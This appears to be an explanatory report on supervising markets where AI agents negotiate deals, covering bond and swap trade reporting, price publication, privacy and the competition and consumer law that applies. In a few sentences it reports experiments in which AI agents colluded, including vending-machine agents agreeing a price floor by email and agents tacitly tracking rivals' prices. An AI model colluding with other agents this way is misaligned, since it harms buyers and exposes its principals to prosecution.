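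An exchange's clearing house would see all of a member's positions on that exchange and could demand more margin. Agents that contract directly could ask a counterparty to disclose its other commitments, but it might refuse or lie. Agents can make and resell commitments quickly, so they might build longer chains of them than people do by telephone, though this is speculation. Such chains would matter mainly for goods that many firms depend on.

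### What reporting achieved in finance

Private bond and swap markets had similar problems, and regulators responded by requiring dealers to report their trades. TRACE, the reporting system for American corporate bonds, began publishing prices in July 2002, starting with a limited group of bonds. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) used insurance companies' trades to estimate that trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose prices became public and by about 20% for bonds whose prices stayed private.

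The 20% fall may have come from investors using the published prices to judge similar bonds, or costs may have been falling anyway. If the whole 20% was a general trend, publication accounts for closer to 30 percentage points of the larger fall. Later results were mixed. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) found lower costs for most of the bonds they tracked but no clear improvement for those that rarely traded. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) found that prices for the same bond became more uniform, while trading fell by 41% in the last group of bonds to have their prices published, most of which were risky. Dealers may have become less willing to hold bonds when everyone could see what they had paid.

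Swap reporting was also meant to show regulators who stood to lose money if a firm failed. When Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG ran into trouble in 2008, regulators couldn't tell who would lose money on the two firms' private contracts. G20 governments agreed in 2009 that firms should report all such contracts to central databases. Under American rules, which began to apply to dealers at the end of 2012, the public sees prices soon after a trade, with delays and size caps for very large trades. Regulators also receive the parties' identities.

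Central databases aren't enough on their own. EU rules require both sides of a swap to report it, and regulators have often had trouble matching the two reports. In 2022, the EU's markets regulator showed that the data it held contained signs of the build-up at Archegos. Comparable reporting of share-based swaps began in the US only in November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed.

### Could agents' deals work the same way?

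Bond trades are unusually easy to report because every bond has a code, units of the same bond are identical, and licensed dealers handle most trades. Used bicycles have no codes, and their sellers have no licence that a regulator could revoke. A bicycle's price also depends on its condition, so a published list of prices would mostly reflect differences between bicycles.

Houses are a useful intermediate case. No two are alike and most sellers are private individuals, yet the land registry for England and Wales publishes the price of nearly every home sold. It can because buyers have to register the property anyway. Cars also have identification numbers and registration records, so they would be a reasonable place to start. An office-cleaning contract has neither, and its price means little without the list of rooms and hours.

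The companies that run agents could report deals, as bond dealers do. If a few companies ran most agents, a supervisor could require them to keep records in a common format and supply random samples. Firms that handle payments could report amounts, but they may not know what the buyer received. Neither source would cover deals made by an agent running on its owner's computer.

Publishing more price data can hurt buyers. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, according to Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), who concluded that the figures had helped suppliers coordinate. Sellers' agents could use such data faster than people could. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices stayed much closer to the competitive level when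 one agent had less information about its rival's prices.

Privacy points in the same direction. A report that someone in a small town paid $31,000 for a particular car on Tuesday may identify the buyer to the neighbours and tell the next dealer what that buyer can afford. A sensible design for cars would follow swap reporting and keep two sets of data:

- The public sees typical prices by model, age, mileage and region, some weeks late, without sellers' names, and only where there are enough sales to hide each one.
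- The supervisor sees a confidential sample of individual deals, with the agents' models, the parties' identities and the messages.

The first set gives a buyer's agent a reference price but makes it hard for a dealer to catch a rival that cut its price last week. The second lets the supervisor look for discrimination, shared errors and collusion. In a market with two suppliers, even a delayed average may reveal too much, because each supplier can subtract its own sales to work out the other's prices.

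A supervisor can also make its own test purchases. Like Ayres and Siegelman, it could send agents with the same mandate, changing only one detail between them, such as the buyer's postcode or stated deadline. This works for goods with no codes or registers and exposes no real customer. It can detect discrimination by a particular seller, but it can't find a chain of hidden obligations.

### What the law requires

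Most binding rules that apply to agents' deals predate them. The table separates them from guidance, speeches and plans, which don't create new duties.

| Place | Binding law | Guidance, statements and plans |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal ban on price-fixing agreements, bond and swap reporting, and New York's required notice of personalised prices | Justice Department speeches on pricing software |
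| European Union | Ban on price-fixing agreements and concerted practices, required notice of personalised prices, and swap reporting | Commission guidelines on algorithms, and a planned Digital Fairness Act |
| United Kingdom | Ban on price-fixing, and consumer law with large fines | Guidance on using AI agents with consumers |
| China | Ban on unreasonable price differences between people set by automated decisions | – |

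Competition law covers some of the collusion in the experiments, but probably not all. American law forbids agreements between competitors to fix prices, and EU law also covers looser "concerted practices". The vending-machine agents that agreed on a price floor by email would very likely have exposed real firms to prosecution. The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues only watched each other's prices, without making any agreement, which is generally lawful when people do it.

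Authorities have warned firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote a speech by Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also reject the excuse that an algorithm set the price.

Shared data has been easier to challenge in court. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private information. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its software only on private data at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues say their experiment supports the theory behind the case. A company that bargains for many competing sellers could face the same objection if its agents pool what they learn.

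The UK has published the most direct official advice on agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, says in its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that firms are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The Act behind it is binding, and firms that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The guidance concentrates on businesses that use agents to serve customers, for example by handling refunds, and doesn't cover what changes when the customer uses an agent too.

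That question also affects the notices that New York and the EU require when a seller uses personal data or automated decisions to personalise a price. A person who sees such a notice may shop around, but a buyer's agent may ignore it and never mention it unless its mandate requires it to get another quote or ask its principal. China's rule doesn't depend on anyone reading a notice, but someone has to compare prices to show that they differ.

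More EU rules may follow. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page says that the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 and that it is expected to address unfair personalisation, especially where firms exploit vulnerable consumers. The proposal would need approval from the Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

Financial rules apply whether a person or a program does the bargaining. If two agents negotiate a corporate bond trade, the dealer still has to report it to TRACE. No rule in the table requires the parties to an ordinary car sale or cleaning contract to report its price to a market supervisor, even if agents negotiated every term.
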